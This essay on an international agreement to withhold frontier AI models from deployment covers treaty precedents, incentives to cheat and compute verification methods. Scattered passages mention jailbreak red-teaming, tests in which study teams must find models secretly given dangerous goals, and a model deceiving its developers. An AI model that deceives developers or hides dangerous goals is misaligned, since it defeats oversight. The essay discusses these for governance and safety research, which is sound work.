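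### Biological weapons and the exception for protection

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 resembles a pure non-deployment agreement, because it banned the use of biological weapons in war but not their possession. Several countries built stockpiles. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It exempts agents in types and quantities that countries can justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", since vaccine researchers may need the same microbes as weapon makers.

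The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran an enormous weapons program, much of it through Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to do civilian medical research. The convention had no inspection system to expose it. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. An agreement that permits AI models for study would offer the same kind of cover, because the permitted and forbidden work need the same equipment and skills.

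The convention's reference to quantities suggests a partial solution. Serving millions of customers takes far more computing power than studying a model, so an agreement could cap how much inference a party runs on each model. But a cap wouldn't stop valuable small-scale use. Most of OpenAI's mathematics papers took only a single prompt, and a cap low enough to prevent such work would probably also prevent serious evaluation.

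### Terms for leaving the agreement

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveys treaties on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, the ozone layer and the climate. None of these treaties includes criteria for ending it entirely once it has achieved its purpose. Most only include rules for how a country may withdraw. An AI agreement needs criteria for ending, because most of its supporters want restraint to last only until people know how to proceed safely.

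Finke considers several conditions for relaxing the limits and grades them on four criteria. One criterion is accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing limits | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
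| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions for later | – | – | High | Medium |

Finke has a limit on training compute in mind, with AI at today's level still in use. The condition about incidents would be a weaker test under a non-deployment agreement, because the withheld models would have few chances to cause any. A clean record would be little evidence of how they would behave once people used them, so the decision to relax the ban would depend even more on what study had found.

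Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organization proposes the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties can't agree on these conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. This is a sensible way to handle what the parties don't know when they sign. But if an extension needs everyone's consent, a government that wants to deploy its models can end the agreement by refusing to extend it.

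Any party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement getting enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starting to build a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when construction started would be free of the agreement by the time it finished. The notice period is shorter than in most treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

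Stockpiles are a reason to want a longer notice period. Under a non-deployment agreement, a member could give notice, prepare its finished models and deploy them on the first legal day, leaving the others only four months to negotiate or get ready. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice. During that time, the departing country would also have to give up or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and the remaining parties could still use force if it later pursued superintelligence. These terms deal with the stockpile by making withdrawal nearly worthless. A government might then refuse to sign, or might cheat instead of leaving, a risk Finke sees in agreements that leave too little sovereignty.

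### What study could find that would justify deployment

Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions only after safety researchers had built a record of solving problems over several years and agreed on how to control superintelligence. They also want strong protection against misuse. Governments could argue for decades about whether these conditions had been met.

Finke describes more specific tests. To meet one of them, based on Olah's work, researchers would have to explain a capable model's outputs with a complete set of intelligible features. This test fits a study-only strategy well, because researchers could try to meet it without deploying anything. But it is extremely demanding, and researchers don't yet agree on how to tell that a set is complete.

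In another test, well-paid attackers would try to make a model produce harmful output. In one example from Finke, testers spent a combined 3,000 hours on a system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Limited testing before deployment can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

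The parties could also test the study teams. An independent body could train many models, secretly give some of them dangerous goals, and ask the teams to identify them. If the teams examined 300 of the altered models and missed none, the parties could be about 95% confident that the miss rate for models of that kind was below 1%. The teams would also have to clear most of the harmless models, because otherwise they could pass by calling every model dangerous.

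Passing the test would not prove that the teams could find a goal that arose by itself, or one that a much stronger model had learned to hide. It would therefore justify deploying only models similar to those tested, and only to a limited group of users at first. The ban could remain in place for more capable models until researchers had passed the test again at that level.

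## Who would have to join, and what each could gain by breaking the agreement

A non-deployment agreement has to bind everyone who could soon deploy a frontier model. The list is fairly short because few organizations can afford to train one. The American developers on it are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. The main Chinese ones are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The American and Chinese governments would also have to join, because a company's promise does not bind its country's army or intelligence services.

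Chip suppliers matter because they help decide who else can train a frontier model. Nvidia designs most of the training chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines TSMC needs. If their governments cooperated, these companies could keep outsiders from catching up. The United States already limits what China can buy. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can get is the second-tier H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", but Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they want to build up a domestic supply. As that supply improves, outside chip suppliers can do less to enforce an agreement.

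Developers of downloadable models have to join before they release a model, since nobody can recall a released model. Many of the best downloadable models come from the Chinese developers already on the list, so this requirement adds few developers. The smallest useful group is therefore the United States and China, eight or so developers under their control, and the few governments that host the chip industry.

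### Why a pact among companies would be weak

American companies probably can't make this agreement by themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to keep their best products off the market is close to a textbook example. Good motives are not a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

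Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and will need government support. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements whose members gain a defense against antitrust suits. However, the act's main purpose is to increase production in emergencies.

A pact among companies would also draw new competitors into the market. The longer the leading developers held back, the more a new company could earn by selling what they would not. Their own employees would know how to build it and could leave to start such a company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competitor, though for other reasons. Unlike a law, a pact can't bind companies that don't exist yet.

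No agreement can control models that people have already downloaded. Outsiders will have at least the capabilities of these models, and can add to them through further training.

### Agreements that already exist

Companies and governments made several promises about advanced AI in the autumn of 2026. None of them bars the deployment of frontier models.

| Commitment | Parties | Main content | Limit on deployment |
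|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of September 12 | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind | Support for a slower pace of improvement | None |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | United States and China | Talks about risks, and a line for handling incidents | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 29 | Six American companies | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None |
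| Paris Call, November 9 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | None |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 19 | United States and China | Human involvement in military decisions | Only on autonomous use in major military operations |

The companies had been moving toward the September statements for months. In June, Anthropic wrote that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa puts the chance of a slowdown at zero and adds that "Elon Musk would never slow down." In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that the statement asked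 the American government to help build the tools for slowing down in case they were needed.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the responses to the essay Amodei published on September 12. Within about an hour, Musk wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements had been a bid for favorable regulation or an election ploy.

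Amodei set the clearest conditions, in a three-step proposal. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second step would place joint limits on the rate of progress of companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Until the third step succeeds, Amodei would not slow down by more than the American lead over China. He also writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Under a deployment ban, companies would have to sacrifice that advantage.

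The White House accord followed on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, so the accord assumes deployment. It creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

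Governments have made weaker commitments to each other. After Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, China and the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

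Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This is the only one of the commitments that rules out a use of AI, and it still allows a model to choose targets if a person approves them. Bessent also said competition between the two countries would continue.

The Paris Call has the widest membership but perhaps the least content. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

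These promises could still be useful to a later agreement. Outside evaluators inside the labs would be well placed to notice forbidden uses, and two governments that report incidents to each other have at least begun to exchange information. But all of the parties are used to giving up little to keep their promises, and under a deployment ban they would have to give up a great deal.

### What a company could gain

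OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. That is nearly $1 billion a week. But OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, The Next Web reported.

OpenAI therefore depends on investors, who are paying for what they expect its future models to earn. Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, or 28 times its annualized revenue. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described how it could reach a valuation of more than $2 trillion. If an agreement exempted models already on sale, companies could keep much of their present income for a while, but they would lose the growth that justifies these valuations. OpenAI might then be unable to raise the money even to train models for study.

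A company that openly broke the agreement by selling a new model could win customers from every competitor that complied. But it would be caught on the first day, and a government could shut the service down. Secret breaches would be more tempting. A developer could use an undeployed model for its own AI research, and outsiders would see only that the lab was making unusually good progress. The developer could also distill the model into an exempt product and sell it as a routine update.

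Restraint also has some commercial value. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practices made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies nearly always become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but points out that Anthropic also tries to stay in the lead, which pushes the others to race. Under a deployment ban, a good reputation would help a company hire researchers, but it seems unlikely to make up for losing most of the company's expected income.

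### What a state could gain

A government has more to gain from secrecy than a company does. A model that finds flaws in software, plans military operations or designs weapons is most useful to a government when the target doesn't know anyone is running it. A government could do this work in classified facilities, where no customers could reveal it. The economic benefits would be harder to hide, since they come from millions of people using the model.

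Fear adds to the temptation to break the agreement. Bessent argues that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. A government that reasons this way might break a deployment ban only to protect itself, without wanting any advantage, but its rival could not tell which motive it had.

In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps says that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes it hard "to take aggressive action together". Trump had told reporters earlier in the month that "Whoever wins with AI wins." At the summit, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

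### What a non-member could gain

Without breaking any promise, a country or company outside the agreement can sell to the customers that members turn away and read whatever the members publish about their models.

If all the American developers joined and the Chinese ones did not, the American companies could go on selling their exempt models, but no better ones. The best Chinese models are perhaps seven to nine months behind, so within about a year the best models on sale anywhere would be Chinese. From then on, members would lose more each month by staying in the agreement, and some would want to leave.

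The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, dealt with a similar problem by banning trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell chips to outsiders and forbid their own companies to use outsiders' models. Refusing to sell chips works only while outsiders can't make good ones themselves. The ban on using outsiders' models would work quite well against a paid service but poorly against a model anyone can download.

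Chip suppliers would have their own reason to object, because a deployment ban would remove most of the demand for chips used to serve customers unless developers bought those chips for research.

### Gan's agreement game

Gan has worked out when two countries could agree to pause AI development and then keep the agreement. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, the two countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to pause or secretly continue development.

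Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for strategic control. If both pause or both race, each gets half of the control. A country that advances without an answer gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs a country 0.8, and pausing costs it 0.2. Mutual restraint is then worth

*C* = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

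to each country. The same method gives *T* = 3.2 for a breach that the other side doesn't answer, *R* = 1.0 for a race, and *S* = 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances.

| Leader's payoff, follower's payoff | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

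Monitoring can change the result. Suppose monitors would discover a breach at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and the other side has *w* months to respond before it loses its position. This is the response window. The chance that the monitors find nothing in time is e^(−*mw*). If they do find the breach in time, the other side restarts its own program and both countries end up in a race, worth 1.0. A country therefore has no reason to cheat if

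2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*).

Rearranging gives

*m* ≥ *ξ* / *w*, where *ξ* = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383.

Here 2.2 is how much better an unanswered breach is than a race, and 1.5 is how much better cooperation is than a race. The larger *ξ* is, the more tempting it is to cheat.

Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so *m* can be at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 findings a month, or one every 18 months on average. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

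The window depends on how long the follower would need to catch up. That time starts at 12 months and shrinks during the pause, because growing compute would let a secret program move faster each month.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Most the countries will pay for | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 0.056 | Yes |
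| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.056 | No |

Cooperation is possible through month 18.9. If the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, cooperation becomes less risky and more valuable, and it can last through month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last through month 31.8, and after that the 36-month pause would end as planned before a secret program could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. With a two-month delay between discovering a breach and responding to it, cooperation can last only through month 10.9.

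The limits are tighter when the countries are more closely matched. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at Gan's baseline cost.

Deterrence in this game is also weaker than it sounds. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of discovering a breach in time is enough to deter a government that accepts Gan's payoffs. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

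Gan also has to assume that a leader overtaken during the pause loses its strategic position. In the full simulation, a leader that waited out all 36 months while the follower cheated would still be the first to reach the most advanced AI, in month 39.6. If only that final result matters, the follower gains little by cheating, and the countries need much less monitoring than the table suggests.

### The game under a deployment ban

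Gan's game is about a pause in development, in which a cheat has to do months of research before it gains anything. Under a pure non-deployment agreement, the cheat already has a finished model. Applying the game to this case requires extra assumptions, and the arithmetic that follows is not Gan's.

Suppose three months of secret use would give a lasting advantage. The parties would then need 0.383 / 3 = 0.128 findings a month. This is 2.3 times the 0.0556 they are willing to pay for, so they would either not sign, or sign and expect each other to cheat.

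| Case | Findings needed per month | Most the parties will pay for | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month window, Gan's payoffs | 0.128 | 0.056 | No |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 0.128 | 0.111 | No |
| Monitoring at 40% of the cost | 0.128 | 0.139 | Yes |
| No risk of catastrophe if both comply (*C* = 2.8) | 0.0669 | 0.0667 | No, but only just |
| Less to gain from cheating (*T* = 2.7) | 0.042 | 0.056 | Yes |
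| Twelve-month window, but compliance is more costly (*C* = 2.2) | 0.051 | 0.044 | No |

Cheaper monitoring could make the agreement hold, but the cost would have to fall by more than half. Making cooperation safer would help surprisingly little, and the agreement would still narrowly fail even if study removed all risk of catastrophe for countries that complied.

Making cheating less profitable would be more effective. *T* has to fall from 3.2 to below about 2.8. The parties could achieve this by capping training, so that their stockpiled models were only slightly better than the ones in public use. They could also lengthen the response window, for example by keeping so few chips outside monitored data centers that no one could use them to run a model on a useful scale.

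Gan's value for *C* may be too high for an agreement not to deploy. Countries that pause development can keep using the AI they have, but countries that give up deployment also lose what their new models could do for them, which makes cooperation worth less. The last row of the table shows that if this loss reduces *C* by only 0.3, even a 12-month window is too short.

The three-month figure could be too pessimistic, because the other side has a stockpile too. Once it discovered the breach, it could deploy its own models within days, without doing any research first. Gan considers a version with equal countries, where a breach succeeds only after it has opened a decisive lead. Cooperation is possible through month 12.4 of a pause if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but is never possible if it takes six.

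How well a deployment ban holds depends heavily on what one side could achieve with a few months of secret use. If the model only drafts documents, the other side can catch up as soon as it learns of the breach. But deploying an equal model afterwards may not undo the damage if the first model has designed its own successor or found a way into the other side's military networks. The agreement is therefore hardest to sustain for the models that people would most want it to cover.

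### Whether it is really a prisoner's dilemma

All of this assumes that each side would rather cheat than cooperate if it could get away with it. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reject that assumption for superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argue that Americans who want to race believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both beliefs are true, they say, a race is extremely dangerous for the country that starts it. Its rival might go to war to avoid losing. The country might lose control of the system in its hurry to build it. If it succeeded, whoever controlled the system could threaten democracy at home.

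Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt or assurance game), in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

In Gan's formulas, a country that advances alone gets (1 − *p*) × 5 − 0.8, where *p* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe. Gan sets *p* at 20%. If *p* is above 34%, the result is less than 2.5, and the country no longer gains by cheating, even if nobody would ever find out. With *p* at 38%, for example, cheating is worth 2.3, and waiting while the other side cheats is worth 0.42.

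Countries in an assurance game still need to trust each other. With these numbers, a country does better by holding back only if it is at least 74% sure that the other will too. If the other races, racing yields 1.0 and holding back yields 0.42. Monitoring would then serve mainly to reassure governments that want to comply, which is easier than deterring governments that want to cheat.

Fear of a race can also weaken an agreement, because it makes the threatened response to a breach less credible. In Gan's game, the injured country responds by restarting its own program, which leads to a race. When Gan runs the game with the risks from the full simulation, including an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than restart, and the follower knows it. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and shrinking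 response windows end the agreement at month 10.4.

The biggest problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument is that the game depends on what governments believe. Amodei thinks being second to China would be a serious danger, and Trump describes AI as a contest to win. A government that thinks the risk of catastrophe is small is still in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the risk is large. If only one government is afraid, the other can take advantage of it.

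The argument also applies to superintelligence, whereas a non-deployment agreement would cover much weaker models, which companies sell every day without expecting disaster. For these models, the prisoner's dilemma seems the better description, though the game might become an assurance game as models grew more dangerous. Studying models could speed up this change, since clear evidence that a model was deceiving its developers would give both governments a reason to fear deploying it.

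### Races with more than two competitors

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe a race among any number of teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a fixed level of skill between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* is the teams' enmity, or how much they mind losing.

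If the teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, each chooses

*s* = *μ* / (*ne*),

up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. If enmity is only half as strong, two teams take every precaution, while five still run a 60% risk. This supports keeping the number of independent developers small. It also suggests that an agreement could do some good merely by making rivals less afraid of each other's success.

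Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that the race is more dangerous when all the teams know each other's skill. The leading team then can't choose a safety level above Δ / *e* without risking its lead, where Δ is the size of that lead over the second team. With two teams and the same values as before, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to cut its precautions to exactly that level.

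A study-only agreement would produce a lot of such information, because the parties would have to show each other what they had trained. This would help them trust each other while the agreement lasted, but if it collapsed, they would start racing with a much better idea of how close their rivals were. The model can't show which effect is larger, because it doesn't include agreements and its teams race only once.

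### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers can restrain each other without much trust. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go on to attack power plants or bomb data centers. Because every state would know this, none would try. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that it already roughly describes the great powers' position.

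Sabotage might deter a breach when the threat to restart one's own program, which is the response in Gan's game, is not credible. A government that will not restart its program because it fears a race could still disable its rival's.

However, it fits a training ban better than a deployment ban. Training a frontier model takes months and a very large cluster, which is hard to hide and easy to damage. A finished model is a file, so a government that expected an attack could keep copies in many places and run them on whatever chips survived. Its rivals would have to destroy much of its computing capacity to prevent that.

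Permitted study and forbidden use look so alike that a nervous government might also bomb a laboratory that had kept to the rules. Even a justified attack could start a war between nuclear powers, and a state that doubted its rival would attack might break the agreement. Small states can't make a comparable threat, so they would depend on large ones for enforcement.

Gan's payoffs also suggest that no punishment can deter cheating if monitoring is too weak. Suppose that monitors have three months to find a breach, that the parties fund enough monitoring to produce 0.0556 findings a month, and that sabotage reduces a discovered cheater's payoff from 1.0 to *P*. A breach would then have an 85% chance of going unnoticed until it succeeded, so *P* would have to be about −1.4 to deter cheating. Even a catastrophe that destroys everything the cheater values has a payoff of only −0.8, the cost of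 having developed the AI.

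## How compliance could be checked

Public release is easy to detect, but secret use inside a company or government is not. A party could run a withheld model on chips it never declared, or on the declared chips its researchers use for study.

Distilling a withheld model into an exempt product would be only partly visible, because customers would notice that the product had improved but wouldn't know why. Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that outside evaluators look for unexplained gains in capability. Researchers can't yet predict a model's capabilities well from what went into its training, so Scher treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

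### Undeclared chips

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends building verification around chips, partly because frontier AI can't do without them and partly because large data centers are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into three problems:

- **Uncontrolled acquisition:** every new chip has to end up in a monitored facility.
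- **Hidden capacity:** inspectors have to find the chips that already exist.
- **Escape from the control regime:** monitored facilities must not break the rules.

They think tracking who acquires AI chips is manageable because so few companies make the necessary parts. ASML and TSMC have almost no competitors at the cutting edge, and only three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data center, and governments could halt production as a last resort.

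Finding existing chips is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. But a chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. Satellite searches reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that an owner could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

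They expect hidden capacity to be the first of the three problems to become unsolvable, because the compute needed for a dangerous model falls over time. The problem is especially serious for a deployment ban, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Suppose that one chip processes 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second and that a coding agent uses 10 million tokens in a working day. A hidden site with 1,000 chips, a tenth of the size that satellites reliably detect, could run about 8,600 agents.

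One reply is to guard the models as well as the chips. A hidden site is much less useful without a copy of a withheld model, so the agreement could require parties to keep all copies in monitored facilities and log every transfer. This would help against companies and thieves, but Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state, and a government that wanted to cheat could demand a copy. Another reply is that the problem should shrink with time, because old chips wear out and the hidden stock can't grow if every new chip goes to a monitored facility.

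The AI Futures Project estimates that, under favorable assumptions, Plan A could limit unmonitored compute to 0.1% of the world's total. That would be about 20,000 of today's chips, which is still a lot for running a finished model. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says it is substantially uncertain about covert projects and that its members had different intuitions about them.

### Telling training from inference

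Declared chips are easier to monitor, but most existing methods are designed to distinguish training from inference. This suits the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which restricts training rather than use. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later take over some of the inspectors' work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that such mechanisms still need better protection against tampering, possibly by states, and against leaks of the owner's data.

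Sensors outside the chip avoid some of these problems because the operator's software can't alter their readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. Training was recognizable mainly by the step that updates the model's parameters, which never happens during inference.

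Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip but recorded the work that an operator had declared and had a program flag anything else, rather than teaching the program what training looks like. The program caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Inspectors would have to watch the baseline recordings being made and regularly test the monitor by running known training, because a monitor that never raises an alarm may not be working.

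Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) covers whole facilities but relies on simulated power data. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) find that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computation a machine could be doing. If inspectors can also re-run the declared work, the limit falls to about 6% of the machine's capacity in the best case.

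A non-deployment agreement needs a different distinction, between study and productive use, which are both inference. One of Kimpson's results suggests how sensors might help. When the baseline left out the reading of prompts, the program flagged all of it as undeclared, so reading and writing evidently draw current differently. Much interpretability work consists of feeding a model existing text and recording its activations, whereas an agent that writes software produces long outputs. A chip declared for interpretability but used all day for writing would therefore deserve a closer look. Nobody seems to have tested sensors for this purpose, and they would not help distinguish evaluations from productive use, because a model also writes a lot during evaluations.

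### Telling study from use, step by step

The most relevant design is a working draft by Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which is meant for rival states that do not trust each other's hardware. Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect to be an approved model doing forbidden work, which is exactly what secret use on a study cluster would be. Adapted to a study-only agreement, an inspection could go as follows:

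1. Inspectors count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras to make sure that none leave. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), this could begin immediately if governments granted access.
2. Devices called network taps copy all the data entering and leaving each group of chips. They send inspectors only hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. Nobody can work back from a hash to the data, but any later change to the data would produce a different hash.
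3. The lab keeps the original data and labels each job with the model, the researcher and the purpose.
4. Inspectors pick hashes at random, and the lab has to produce the matching data inside a sealed room at the facility.
5. Computers in that room re-run each sampled job to check that the declared model really produced the recorded output.
6. Software reads the job and judges whether its content fits the declared purpose.
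7. Inspectors compare the total volume of inference with what the declared study should need.
8. Reviewers check what leaves the facility, and inspectors interview the people who work there.

The hashes matter because they commit the lab to a record before it knows which jobs inspectors will pick. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes taps whose output can be checked by several parties that don't trust each other. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a separate research note by Cankaya, estimates that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the facility's price.

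Re-running a job can give slightly different results, even with the same model and input. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result, and that order can depend on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (2025) therefore uses a statistical comparison that tolerates harmless numerical differences, instead of requiring an exact match.

Nobody has yet built the whole system. The hardware engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

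| Method | What it can show | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Ready, but needs access |
| Power sensors | Training or inference | Tested on single chips |
| Network taps and hashes | A fixed record of what went in and out | Pilot under construction |
| Re-running sampled jobs | The declared model did the declared job | Pilot under construction |
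| Automated reading of jobs | Study or use | Companies screen for misuse, but can't yet prove full coverage to outsiders |
| Volume compared with a study budget | Large-scale use | Only proposed |

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing inference and finds that 15 already have a commercial technical basis, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on development and deployment in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. These conclusions are compatible because Ansari rates existing tools, while the more optimistic report assumes that governments would build and install special verification hardware. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

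### A worked example

Suppose a study-only lab declares a cluster of 10,000 chips. At 1,000 tokens per second per chip, the cluster can process 864 billion tokens a day. The lab uses most of this capacity to train its next model and the rest for study. All figures in the table are assumptions chosen to show the method.

| Item in the study budget | Assumed need | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 300 researchers, 200 million tokens each | 60 billion |
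| Evaluations | 20,000 tasks, 1 million tokens each | 20 billion |
| Allowance for repeats and errors | 25% of the above | 20 billion |
| **Total** | **About 12% of capacity** | **100 billion** |

If the records show 300 billion tokens of inference a day, the lab has to explain a surplus of 200 billion. That is enough to run 20,000 coding agents at 10 million tokens each a day, and it would be hard to justify as study. Power sensors can distinguish training from inference, which lets inspectors check that the inference total is complete. Some training complicates the count because the model generates large numbers of answers and learns from them. The lab would need to declare those tokens separately.

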